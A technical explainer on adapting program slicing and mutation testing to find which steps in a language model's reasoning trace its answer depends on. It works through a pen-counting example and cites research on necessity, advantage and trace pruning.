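# Using program slicing and mutation testing to find the steps a model's reasoning depends on

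## Program slicing, mutation testing and reasoning traces

Program slicing finds the statements in a program that can affect a chosen value. Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and counts how many of the faulty copies the tests catch. Both techniques come from software engineering in the 1970s. According to Tip's *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (1994), Mark Weiser presented the first definition of a slice in 1979. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman trace mutation testing to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton.

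A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, often writes out its working before it gives an answer. This text is its reasoning trace, and a step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Some steps advance a calculation while others are asides or checks, and it is often hard to tell by reading which ones the final answer depends on. Those steps are called load-bearing, though "depends" has to be defined each time. Programmers have a similar difficulty with long programs, and they use slicing and mutation testing, among other techniques, to deal with it. It is still unclear how much of either technique can be applied to English text.

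### Slicing a six-line program

The following program works out how many pens remain after someone buys three boxes of twelve and gives eight pens away.

```
(1) n = 3
(2) total = 12 * n
(3) colour = "blue"
(4) left = total - 8
(5) assert left + 8 == total
(6) print(left)
```

Line 5 is an assertion, a check that stops the program if its condition is false.

Suppose line 6 prints a wrong number. A programmer would check where `left` got its value, then where `total` got its value, and would ignore the colour. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) presented slicing as a formal version of this habit and reported experimental evidence that programmers use slices when they debug. In a later paper of the same name, Weiser (1984) defined the starting point, the slicing criterion, as a statement paired with a set of variables to observe there. For the pen program, the criterion is line 6 and the variable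 `left`.

A slicer needs two facts about each line, namely which variables it uses and which it changes. Line 2 uses `n` and changes `total`. Line 4 uses `total` and changes `left`. When one line uses a value that another produced, there is a data dependence between them. Drawing each line as a node, with an arrow to every line that uses its value, gives the program's dependency graph:

```
(1) ---> (2) ---> (4) ---> (6)
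          |        |
          |        v
          +-----> (5)      (3)
```

The backward slice contains every line from which the arrows lead to the criterion. Weiser's algorithm finds it by moving up the program with a list of the variables that still matter. Just before line 6, the list holds `left`. Line 5 changes no variable, so the list stays the same. Line 4 sets `left` from `total`, so line 4 joins the slice and `total` replaces `left` on the list. Line 3 sets `colour`, which is not on the list, so line 3 stays out. Line 2 joins the slice, and `n` replaces `total` on the list. Line 1 then joins, which leaves the list empty. With the print statement on line 6, the slice is lines 1, 2, 4 and 6.

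A slice must also account for control dependence, where one line determines whether another runs. Weiser gives the example of a program that reads X, sets Z to 1 if X is less than 1 and to 2 otherwise, and then writes Z. The line with the "if" affects what the program writes, but data dependence misses it because it changes no variable. Under Weiser's rule, a branch belongs in the slice if it can determine whether a statement already in the slice runs.

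Line 5 is an assertion that uses `left` and `total` but produces nothing, so it can belong in the slice only by controlling whether another line runs. Weiser's rule for such control applies to statements with more than one possible successor. If the control-flow graph is a straight line, line 5 has one successor, line 6, and stays out of the slice. If the graph also has an arrow from line 5 to the end of the program, for when the check fails, then line 5 decides whether line 6 runs, and any slice that must include line 6 must also include line 5.

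*Semantic Correctness of Dependence-Based Slicing for Interprocedural, Possibly Nonterminating Programs* (Masud and Lisper, 2020) describes two families of control dependence that correspond to this choice. One gives slices that are sensitive to non-termination, which preserve every way the original program could fail to finish. The other gives insensitive slices, which may lose some of them. Masud and Lisper treat a run that gets stuck at a condition with no next statement as non-terminating, and a failed assertion fits that description. An insensitive slice of the pen program can therefore leave out line 5, which a sensitive slice keeps.

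The check in line 5 can never fail, since subtracting 8 from a whole number and then adding 8 always gives the original number. A slicer that works only from dependences does no arithmetic, so it cannot detect this. In *Path-Sensitive Backward Slicing*, Jaffar, Murali and colleagues built a slicer that follows the separate paths through a program, collects the conditions each path requires, and uses a theorem prover to discard paths whose conditions contradict each other. The path on which the check fails is one of these, so the check can be left out of the slice.

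Slices usually contain more than they need to. Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Practical slicers err towards keeping lines, and Jaffar and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that slices are "sometimes too big to be useful". Slices can also be too small. Crichton (2022), in *Revisiting Program Slicing with Ownership-Based Information Flow*, watched programmers debug with a slicing tool and found that slices helped them locate relevant code but sometimes left out code they needed to understand the bug. Similarly, the steps that affect the answer in a reasoning trace are not always the ones that help a reader understand it.

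### Static and dynamic slices

Weiser's slices are static, which means that they account for every input the program might receive. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, defined a slice for a single run instead. They reasoned that a programmer who is debugging needs to explain one particular failure, not the runs that went well. A dynamic slicing criterion has three parts: the input, a position in the run, and the variables of interest at that position. A static slicer works on the program text, whereas a dynamic slicer works on the trajectory, the list of instructions in the order the computer executed them.

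The pen program takes no input and every successful run is the same, so it does not show the difference between static and dynamic slices. Suppose line 1 reads `n` from the keyboard, and a new line after line 2 adds twelve free pens if `n` is more than 10. A static slice has to keep the new line, because it changes the result when `n` is 20. When `n` is 3, the program never adds the free pens, so the dynamic slice for that run leaves the new line out.

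Korel and Laski's example is a sorting program of fifteen numbered instructions, run on the list (2, 4), which is already in order. The dynamic slice for the second element of the output has two instructions, the one that reads the list and the one that prints it, because nothing in between gave that element a new value. A static slice would also have to include the sorting loop, because the loop could change that element on other lists. The dynamic slice for the first element is larger. On this run, the program stores the first element as the smallest so far and then writes it back to the same position. The slice includes the instructions that do this, even though they only replace a 2 with a 2. A dynamic slice tracks which values were used to produce others, so it can include an instruction that made no difference to the result.

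### Mutation testing

Slicing analyzes the structure of a program or of a run, while mutation testing changes the program and checks whether its test results change. Each changed copy, called a mutant, has one small change, which a tool makes by applying a fixed rule such as "replace a minus with a plus". Mothra, an early system for Fortran, had 22 such rules. Once the original program passes its tests, the tool runs the same tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original's, and a mutant that no test kills survives.

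Take a single test for the pen program, which runs it and expects it to print 28.

| Line | Change | Result of the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `total - 8` becomes `total + 8` | `left` is 44, the assertion fails, nothing prints | Killed |
| 3 | `"blue"` becomes `"red"` | Prints 28 | Survives |
| 2 | `12 * n` becomes `n * 12` | Prints 28 | Survives, and is equivalent |

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. The line 2 mutant is equivalent under any reasonable definition of behaviour, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. Whether the line 3 mutant is equivalent depends on what counts as behaviour. A test that inspected the variable `colour` would kill it, but a test that looks only at the printed number would not, so the mutant is equivalent for someone who cares only about that number.

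The choice affects the mutation score, which is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. If the colour counts as part of the program's behaviour, the test kills one mutant out of two and scores 50%. If only the printed number counts, the test kills one out of one and scores 100%.

Programmers use survivors to find gaps in their tests. If line 1 read `n` from the keyboard, a mutant that replaced `12 * n` with `12 * 3` would survive a test with three boxes but die on a test with five, where the original prints 52 and the mutant still prints 28. A programmer who saw the mutant survive the first test would know to add the second. An equivalent mutant also survives, but it reveals no gap, so examining it wastes the programmer's time. No general procedure can identify all such mutants, because whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable. Tian, Cao and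 colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite earlier research that put the share of equivalent mutants in real projects between 4% and 39%. They also tested language models as detectors on 3,302 pairs of Java methods. The models did better than the older tools, and the best results came from fine-tuning, that is, further training on labelled examples, rather than from prompting alone.

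If a line lies outside the backward slice, changing the value it computes cannot change the printed number, so output tests cannot kill the mutant. The colour line is an example. But a mutant can also survive when its line is in the slice, as the `n * 12` mutant of line 2 does. A surviving mutant is therefore weak evidence that a line is irrelevant, because that particular change may make no difference or the test may be unable to show it.

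The use of such small faults rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a faulty program differs from a correct one by a few small mistakes. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, put it more exactly as the assumption that either the program computes the intended function or some program "close" to it does. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors will in many cases also uncover much more complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* as a way to save work, since a tester would then be able to try single changes and skip the enormous number of combinations.

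The evidence for coupling is mostly experimental. Jia and Harman describe studies by Jeff Offutt in which tests that killed the mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three, though the programs were small. Budd and colleagues proved a version of the effect for decision tables, which are simple programs that match a set of yes-or-no conditions against rules and carry out the actions each rule lists. Their proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions. They show that the effect can fail without this requirement by giving two tables that agree on eight inputs, which are enough to kill every mutant of the first table, but differ on a ninth. Coupling therefore holds for many programs but can fail for some, and we can't assume it holds for English sentences without checking.

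### Reasoning traces and the pen example

Here is the pen problem as a question for a language model. A box holds 12 pens. Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 8 pens. How many pens does she have left? The model might write the following short trace.

- S1: She buys 3 boxes.
- S2: 3 × 12 = 36.
- S3: The pens may be blue.
- S4: 36 − 8 = 28.
- S5: Check: 28 + 8 = 36.
- Answer: 28.

The steps match the program line by line, with the answer in place of the print statement. If the slicing criterion is the answer, the backward slice appears to be S4, S2 and S1. S3 is an off-path step, meaning it is outside the slice. S5 raises the same problem as the assertion. The answer uses no number from S5, but the model might have reworked the sum if the check had failed. To mutate the trace, one would change a step, for example S4 to 36 + 8 = 44, and see whether the model still answers 28.

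Each part of the comparison has a weak point. A slicer can tell from the text of line 4 which variables it uses, because the language lets a line use only the variables it names. When a model writes S4, its input includes the question and all the earlier steps, even the remark about the colour, so the wording of S4 doesn't prove that its 36 came from S2. The model may have worked out 28 before it wrote any of the steps.

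A trace is also closer to a trajectory than to a program. It records one run on one question, and no text specifies in advance what the model would write if Ana had bought five boxes. Any slice of a trace is therefore dynamic. Korel and Laski could assume that a given input always leads to the same trajectory, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a trace with different steps and occasionally a different answer. A single rerun after a change cannot separate the effect of the change from chance.

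Mutation testing also has a different purpose when applied to reasoning traces. Programmers alter code to learn about their tests, while researchers alter a step in a trace to learn about that step, using the final answer as the only test. If the answer stays the same under every alteration, the step might be irrelevant, or the model might have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so.

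### Access to raw traces

All these experiments require the trace itself, and most also require a way to edit it and have the model continue from the edited version. As of late 2026, the largest American developers provide neither to outsiders for their main commercial models.

OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes models that produce "internal reasoning tokens" (words or fragments of words) before they respond. OpenAI does not expose the raw tokens, but customers can request a summary. They can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next message, so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

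Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Its newest general model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026 with reasoning that is always on, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Developers see a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", according to Anthropic's documentation, and many of its models leave out even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic returns the full reasoning as an encrypted block. For certain accounts and models, it also rejects any request that alters the instructions or messages before such a block. The developer can remove the block and try again, but the model then continues without that reasoning. Earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

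A summary is a poor substitute for the trace. Its sentences are not the steps that the model wrote, and it may merge or drop some of those steps. A dependency graph drawn from it would show the dependencies among the summary's sentences rather than among the model's steps. Editing the summary also has no effect on the reasoning it describes.

By contrast, developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. *What is reasoning*, a blog post from August 2026, shows that gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, outputs its reasoning as ordinary text between special markers, followed by the answer between markers of its own. A user in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, confirms that gpt-oss gives full access to this text. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen return their reasoning word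 for word, according to Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI. A researcher who has the parameters can place any text after the opening marker, including the pen trace with S4 altered, and have the model continue from there.

Outside researchers can therefore slice and mutate the traces of open-weight models, and of a few older commercial models from when their developers still showed the full text. Only the developers of the leading closed models can run the same experiments on those models, and results from one group may not hold for the other.

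## Deciding what "load-bearing" means and what can be guaranteed

Anyone with an open-weight model can delete or rewrite a step in a trace and see what happens to the answer, but they can't interpret the result without defining what it means for an answer to depend on a step. Researchers use several definitions, which give different results even for the pen trace.

### Four definitions

A step is logically needed if the argument has a gap without it. In the pen trace, S4 subtracts 8 from 36, and only S2 explains where the 36 comes from, so the argument needs both. It does not need S3 or S5. S1 repeats a fact from the question, so the argument needs it only if the reader can't look back at the question. Which steps are needed also depends on how much a single step may cover. The question alone implies the answer 28, so a reader who accepts the whole calculation as one step needs none of the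 steps in the trace.

Logical need is a property of the written argument, so a reader can judge it without running the model. The other definitions concern the model's behaviour, and measuring them requires rollouts, which are sampled continuations that run from a chosen point to the model's final answer.

A step is necessary if the answer changes without it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt a definition from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Their probability of necessity is

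```
PN = P( new answer ≠ y  |  original answer = y, S, q )
```

Here q is the question, S is the original trace and y is the correct answer. The new answer is the one the model gives after someone replaces a step with a false version and the model rewrites every later step. Suppose S2 becomes 3 × 12 = 46. If the model then writes 46 − 8 = 38 in six of ten rollouts and returns to 36 in the other four, the probability of necessity for S2 is 0.6.

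Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose a similar test, which counts a claim as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. They also describe an error that makes the test hard to interpret. A model may give the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next calculation without mentioning the change. If a researcher planted the 16, the model might correct it in the same way, and the length would look irrelevant even though the answer depends on it.

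A set of steps is sufficient if the answer survives when the model has little else to go on. Yu and colleagues define sufficiency for a whole trace, as the probability that supplying the trace would turn a wrong answer into the correct one:

```
PS = P( answer with S = y  |  answer without S ≠ y, q )
```

To find load-bearing steps, a researcher has to apply the idea to part of a trace. They could keep only the chosen steps, make the model answer immediately, and count how often it gives the original answer. S4 would probably pass on its own because it contains 28. S5 also contains 28, so a step that only checks the work can be sufficient. The count means little without a baseline, since a model that can answer 28 from the question alone will do so whichever steps are kept.

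The fourth definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step by its advantage, which is the change in the model's chance of reaching the answer of interest once it has written the step. Let s be the question and all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. The reward is 1 if the model ends at the answer of interest and 0 otherwise.

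```
V(s)      = chance of reward 1 when the model continues from s
Q(s, a)   = chance of reward 1 when the model continues from s followed by a
Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)
```

We can estimate both chances with rollouts. If 60 of 100 rollouts that start just before a step reach 28, and 90 of 100 that start just after it do, the estimated advantage is 0.3. A negative advantage means the step made the answer less likely.

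### Where the definitions disagree

Imagine a model that always solves the pen problem when it can write out its working, but is right only 40% of the time when it has to answer immediately. The table applies the four definitions to its trace, with invented numbers.

| Step | Logically needed? | Probability that the answer changes if the step is altered | Correct answers with only this step | Advantage |
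|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: She buys 3 boxes | Only if the reader can't see the question | 0.3 | 40% | 0 |
| S2: 3 × 12 = 36 | Yes | 0.6 | 95% | 0 |
| S3: The pens may be blue | No | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| S4: 36 − 8 = 28 | Yes | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| S5: Check: 28 + 8 = 36 | No | 0.1 | 90% | 0 |

Every advantage is zero because the model reaches 28 in all its rollouts, both before and after each step. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that evaluates one part of the expression is logically necessary, because a substantially different step might have led to a wrong answer, but its advantage is still zero. They consider this the right result, since an observer learns nothing new from the step about what the model will finally answer.

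Some algebra shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let p be the chance that the model's next step has the same content as the step in the trace, and let D be the chance of reaching the answer after a step with different content. If all versions with the same content do equally well, then V = pQ + (1 − p)D, and so

```
Adv = Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − D)
```

The difference Q − D measures necessity. Suppose it is 0.6 for S2. If the model would write 3 × 12 = 36 in 99% of rollouts, the advantage of S2 is only 0.006. If the model would write it in half of them, the advantage is 0.3. Advantage is therefore large only when a step matters and the model could easily have missed it. Du and colleagues recommend advantage for problems at the edge of a model's abilities. In one geometry problem, they found a step with an advantage of about 0.42, which exposed a sign error.

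In the extreme case of a program with a fixed input, the next line is always the same, so p is 1 and every line has an advantage of zero, including the lines in the slice. Advantage is therefore a poor guide to what a slicer would keep. Necessity is a better guide because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the value had been different.

### The correct answer and the answer given

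Each definition also needs a target answer. Yu and colleagues use the correct answer, while Du and colleagues mostly use the answer the model gave in the original trace, right or wrong, and call the result self-advantage.

The two targets, the correct answer and the answer given, are the same when the model is right but can give opposite results when it is wrong. Suppose the model writes 36 − 8 = 26 in S4 and answers 26. Before S4, 95% of rollouts end at 28 and 3% at 26. After it, 8% end at 28 and 90% at 26. The advantage of S4 is therefore −0.87 for the correct answer and +0.87 for the answer given. A programmer who slices on a wrong printed value wants to know where that value came from, and the equivalent target for a trace is the answer given. The correct answer is the better target for improving the model's accuracy.

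### Direct and total effects

A change to S2 can affect the answer directly, because the model may use S2 when it writes the answer. It can also affect the answer indirectly, by leading the model to write a different S4, which then changes the answer. The total effect includes both.

To measure the direct effect, a researcher changes S2, leaves the later steps as they are, and asks for the answer. If S2 now reads 3 × 12 = 46 but S4 still reads 36 − 8 = 28, the model will probably answer 28, and S2 will appear not to matter. To measure the total effect, the researcher lets the model rewrite everything after S2, as Yu and colleagues do. A backward slice matches the total effect more closely than the direct effect because it follows arrows through any number of intermediate lines.

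Leaving the later steps in place also hides control dependence, the effect of a check on which steps follow it. Suppose a researcher changes S5 to a check that fails, then makes the model answer immediately. The model cannot redo the calculation, even if it would have done so when allowed to write the steps after S5.

### Pruning traces by necessity and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues combined necessity and sufficiency in a procedure for shortening traces. For each step, they consider the probability that the original trace gives the correct answer and the altered trace does not. They call this the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. If the original trace always gives the correct answer, it simplifies to

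```
PNS = 1 − P( correct answer | step replaced, later steps rewritten )
```

The procedure prunes only traces that lead to the correct answer. It goes through the steps in order. At each one, a model writes a replacement meant to differ in meaning from the original, then continues the trace to the end. It does this several times, and a second model scores each new trace for coherence, logic and its final answer. The step's PNS is one minus the average score. The procedure keeps the step if its PNS is above a chosen threshold and drops it otherwise.

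The team tested the procedure on three sets of mathematics questions and one of everyday reasoning questions. The table shows the results for traces by Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the replacements in both cases. Each cell gives the figures before and after pruning.

| Questions | Qwen-2.5-72B: steps | Qwen-2.5-72B: accuracy | QwQ-32B: steps | QwQ-32B: accuracy |
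|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% | 17.8 → 7.4 | 83.2% → 88.0% |
| MATH-500 (intermediate mathematics) | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% |

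Many of the traces were much longer than necessary. On the school problems, the procedure removed about three quarters of the steps from one model's traces and almost nine tenths from the other's. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because the procedure uses the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when answering a new question.

A better test of usefulness is whether models learn from the pruned traces. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,229 of them. On MATH-500, it went from 77 steps per question to 33, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training the same model on the unpruned versions raised its accuracy further, to 81.6%, but it used 55 steps per question. Two other small models were more accurate and used fewer steps when trained on the pruned traces than on the unpruned ones.

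The PNS score is a biased way to find load-bearing steps. It compares the original trace, which keeps its later steps, to traces whose later steps the model rewrote. Suppose the trace for a hard problem opens with an irrelevant remark, and the model solves the problem in only 20% of fresh attempts. After the remark is replaced, the model still succeeds 20% of the time, so the remark scores 0.8 and is probably kept, although its content made no difference. One could correct this by also having the model rewrite the later steps after the original remark and comparing the two success rates.

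The AIME results fit this explanation. Qwen-2.5-72B solved only 16.7% of those problems at first, and pruning removed almost none of its steps. But hard problems may also need more of their steps, and the published averages can't separate the two explanations.

The simplified formula also assumes that the original trace always gives the correct answer, which the procedure checks with a single run. Without that assumption, Yu and colleagues must instead assume that making a step false never turns a wrong final answer into a right one. A model could violate this assumption by spotting an obvious error, rechecking all its work and also finding an older mistake.

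### What a program slice guarantees

The measures above are estimates, but a program slice comes with a proof that it preserves specific behavior of the original program. Weiser defined a slice as a runnable program made by deleting statements from the original. If the original halts on an input, the slice must also halt, and the chosen variables must have the same values at the slicing criterion in both programs.

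In *The Semantics of Program Slicing*, Reps and Yang proved a stronger result for slices taken from a dependency graph. Whenever the original program halts, the program and the slice compute the same sequence of values at every line in the slice. In the pen program, lines 1, 2, 4 and 6 on their own therefore print 28 and give `n`, `total` and `left` the same values as the full program does. The proof covers a small language with assignments, conditions and loops. It doesn't cover runs that go on forever or that crash, for example by dividing by zero.

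The guarantee lets a programmer ignore everything outside the slice. It doesn't imply that everything inside the slice matters, and Weiser points out that the whole program always counts as a slice of itself. The aim is to find a smaller one. The proof that no algorithm can always find the smallest uses a program like this:

```
(1) read(x)
(2) if x:
        run a function that never uses x
(3)     x = 1
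    else:
(4)     x = 2
(5) write(x)
```

Suppose the criterion is the value of `x` at line 5. If the function finishes, line 3 can set the value that the program writes, so the slice needs line 3. If the function never finishes, the program never reaches line 3, and the smallest slice leaves it out. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore have to determine whether any given function finishes, which no algorithm can do.

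When a program calls a routine whose code the slicer can't see, Weiser has the slicer assume that the routine uses and changes every outside variable it could reach. The slice may then contain unnecessary lines, but it won't leave out a line that matters.

### Why mutants outside a slice survive

The slicing guarantee explains why output tests can't kill a mutant like the one that changed `"blue"` to `"red"`. Let P be a program and S its slice for the printed number. If we make a mutant by changing one line of P outside S, then deleting every line outside S from the mutant gives S again, because the changed line is deleted too. As long as S is also a valid slice of the mutant, the guarantee means that P and the mutant both print the same number as S.

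The argument requires that the change create no new dependence leading into the slice and that the mutant run to the end. In the pen program, replacing `colour = "blue"` with `total = 5` would break the first condition, and the program would print −3. Replacing it with `colour = 1 / 0` would break the second, because the program would crash before it printed anything.

In *The Relationship Between Program Dependence and Mutation Analysis*, Harman, Hierons and Danicic (2001) used this link to propose a form of mutation testing that begins and ends with dependence analysis. The first analysis removes a class of equivalent mutants before testing. The last helps people examine the few mutants that the automated stages could not classify. They also suggested using dependences to generate test inputs that kill the non-equivalent mutants.

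If a mutant outside a proposed slice dies, and its change met both conditions, the slice is wrong. Mutation can therefore refute a slice, but it can't prove one correct, because a mutant can survive for other reasons, as `n * 12` did.

If the slice S1, S2 and S4 is right for the pen trace, changing S3 should not affect the answer. If changing S3 to "The pens may be red" made the model answer 28 noticeably less often, the slice would be incomplete. Changing S3 to "Two of the pens may be missing" would be an unfair test, because the new sentence adds a fact relevant to the question, much as `total = 5` interferes with the calculation. A tool can check whether a change to a program creates a new dependence, but for a trace someone has to judge this from the meaning of the sentence.

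### What a trace lacks

The guarantee for programs depends on features of programming languages that reasoning traces don't have. The first is a reliable list of the variables that each line uses and changes. In a trace, a reader has to guess what each step uses. For example, the 36 in S4 may not have come from S2.

The words and numbers may not even have their ordinary meaning for the model. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that computes a number sequence beginning 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The system could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back, and work equally well. A reader who took the written numbers literally would misunderstand every step. Real models might use more complicated codes, but Levy and colleagues also suggest that learning from huge amounts of ordinary text could incline models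 to use words in their usual sense.

The second missing feature is an interpreter separate from the thing under study. Python's rules determine what line 4 of the pen program does, and editing line 2 doesn't change those rules. In a trace, the model both writes the steps and reads them back, and nothing forces it to follow them. If an edit puts 46 in S2, the equivalent Python program would subtract 8 from 46, but a model might continue with 46, return to 36 or start again. The edit can also change how the model treats the rest of the trace, for instance by making it more likely to recheck the arithmetic. The result then reflects the model's reaction to the edit as well as the role of the original step.

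Also, unlike a program without random elements, a model usually doesn't give a fixed output for a fixed input. Levy and colleagues treat the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, as part of the input. This makes a run repeatable, but runs before and after an edit are still hard to compare. Changing "blue" to "red" slightly alters the probabilities of later words, which could change one of those words by accident even with the same seed.

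The comparison therefore has to be between the proportions of rollouts that reach each answer, which are uncertain when there are few rollouts. Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts on each side. With that number and a true chance near one half, the difference between the two proportions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which can easily hide a small effect.

Finally, every value a program uses is computed somewhere in its text, but a model can compute things without writing them down. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The board has to contain whatever the person needs to continue, but much of the thinking never appears on it. Similarly, a model could go straight from S1 to the answer 28 without writing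 a step for the multiplication, and no method that only selects among written steps could find that step.

Unwritten computation also makes it harder to define a trace "without" a step. Levy and colleagues note that each extra token, whatever it is, gives the model slightly more computation. Deleting S3 could therefore affect the answer even if replacing "blue" with "red" does not. The deletion would then show that the extra computation was useful, but not that the model used the colour.

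### The whole trace as the only safe slice

These gaps lead to a simple argument against slicing traces at all. A model writes one token at a time, and it reads everything so far before each one. Levy and colleagues express this as

```
next text = text so far + M(text so far)
```

where M is the model. Any earlier word can affect M's output, so a dependency graph that includes every possible influence has an arrow from each step to all later ones. The backward slice of the answer is then the entire trace, along with the question. The same thing would happen to a program in which every line called a routine with hidden code, if the slicer assumed the worst each time.

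The argument is correct that nothing in a model's design rules out the blue pens influencing the answer. The design does give one useful guarantee, which is that the model has no hidden memory that changes while the text stays the same. Models store some results of earlier processing to save time, but Levy and colleagues explain that the model could recompute all of these from the text. So if two runs have the same text up to a given point, any later difference comes from the random choices.

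However, a slice that contains everything doesn't help anyone find the load-bearing steps. One response is to measure how strong each dependence is and ignore the weak ones. Atkey and Perera (2025), in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*, give a precedent from programs, a total in which a purchase and a refund cancel out. A yes-or-no analysis reports that the total depends on the price, but the numerical derivative of the total with respect to the price is zero. For a trace, the strength of a dependence could be how much the proportion of rollouts reaching 28 changes when someone alters the step.

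This makes small slices possible, but it replaces the proof with a measurement that covers only the alterations someone tried. A threshold can also exclude weak effects that add up. If twenty steps each shift the chance of the answer by one percentage point, a two-point threshold would exclude them all, though together they might shift it by twenty points.

Repeated steps cause a similar problem. Suppose the model works out 3 × 12 = 36 twice, in two different ways, and the researcher alters only one copy. The model may rely on the intact copy and still answer 28. Each copy then seems unnecessary, even if altering both would change the answer. Mutation testers can handle such cases by making two changes at once, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for a trace of 100 steps.

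A measured slice therefore needs a test as a whole. Let K be the steps that the researcher keeps, and let ε be the largest difference they are willing to accept. A natural counterpart to the slicing guarantee is that, for every possible answer a,

```
| P( answer = a | q, K ) − P( answer = a | q, S ) |  ≤  ε
```

For the pen trace, a researcher could give the model only S1, S2 and S4 and check whether it answers 28 about as often as it does with the full trace. If it does, those steps are sufficient for that model and that question. The model may still have used other steps in the original run. It may also be able to answer 28 from the question alone, in which case even an empty slice would pass this test.

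## Splitting a trace into steps and slicing its dependency graph

Before slicing a reasoning trace, a researcher has to divide it into steps and decide which earlier steps each one uses. Most recent work uses another language model to identify these dependencies, and often to divide the trace as well. Computing a slice from the resulting dependency graph is mechanical, so mistakes in the slice come from how the trace was divided or which dependencies were identified.

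### Choosing the unit

The simplest way to split a trace into steps is by sentence or paragraph. A sentence usually makes one claim, but long traces contain many fragments, such as "Hmm", that mean little alone. A paragraph is easier to interpret but may combine a calculation with an aside.

Some researchers split instead at words that often mark a new thought. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) starts a new chunk at any of 32 words and phrases, among them "Wait", "Alternatively", "So" and "That seems right". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also splits at marker words but merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. On one model's traces, the resulting boundaries agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of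 the time.

*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits a trace at line breaks, then uses GPT-5 to merge fragments and divide steps that do more than one thing. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) mostly has the model write its reasoning as three to ten numbered steps in a fixed format, each covering a subgoal rather than a single sentence.

The choice of unit changes the slice, as the pen trace shows.

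| Unit | Steps | Slice of the answer | Steps off the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | S1, S2, S3, S4, S5 | S1, S2, S4 | 2 of 5 |
| Two sentences | S1–S2, S3–S4, S5 | S1–S2, S3–S4 | 1 of 3 |
| At least 100 characters | S1–S5 | The whole trace | None |

If each step is two sentences, the slice must keep the remark about the colour because it shares a step with the subtraction. The whole trace is only 85 characters long, so the merging rule of Banfi and colleagues would make it a single step. Studies that split traces differently can therefore report different shares of off-path steps for the same traces.

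### Asking a model what each step uses

Liu and colleagues give a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the question and the numbered steps. For each step, it has to list the earlier steps whose results are enough to derive it, with nothing to spare:

```
support(step) = a set of earlier steps such that
    question + the set               is enough to derive the step
    question + any smaller part of it   is not
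```

The instructions forbid an arrow between two steps that only share a topic. The model lists the supporting steps for each step and for the answer, and gives a reason for each list. The definition requires a step to be "locally derivable" from its support, which roughly means that it follows in one small inference. Without that condition, every list for the pen trace could be empty, since the question alone implies 28.

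A step can have more than one such set. If the pen trace worked out 3 × 12 = 36 twice, S4 would need only one of the copies. The model would have to name one, and the other would be left off the path even if the model that wrote the trace had used it. A slice built from minimal sets can therefore be too small, unlike a sound program slice. Banfi and colleagues merge steps with the same content into one node before analyzing the graph. About 11% of the steps in their traces had the same content as another step.

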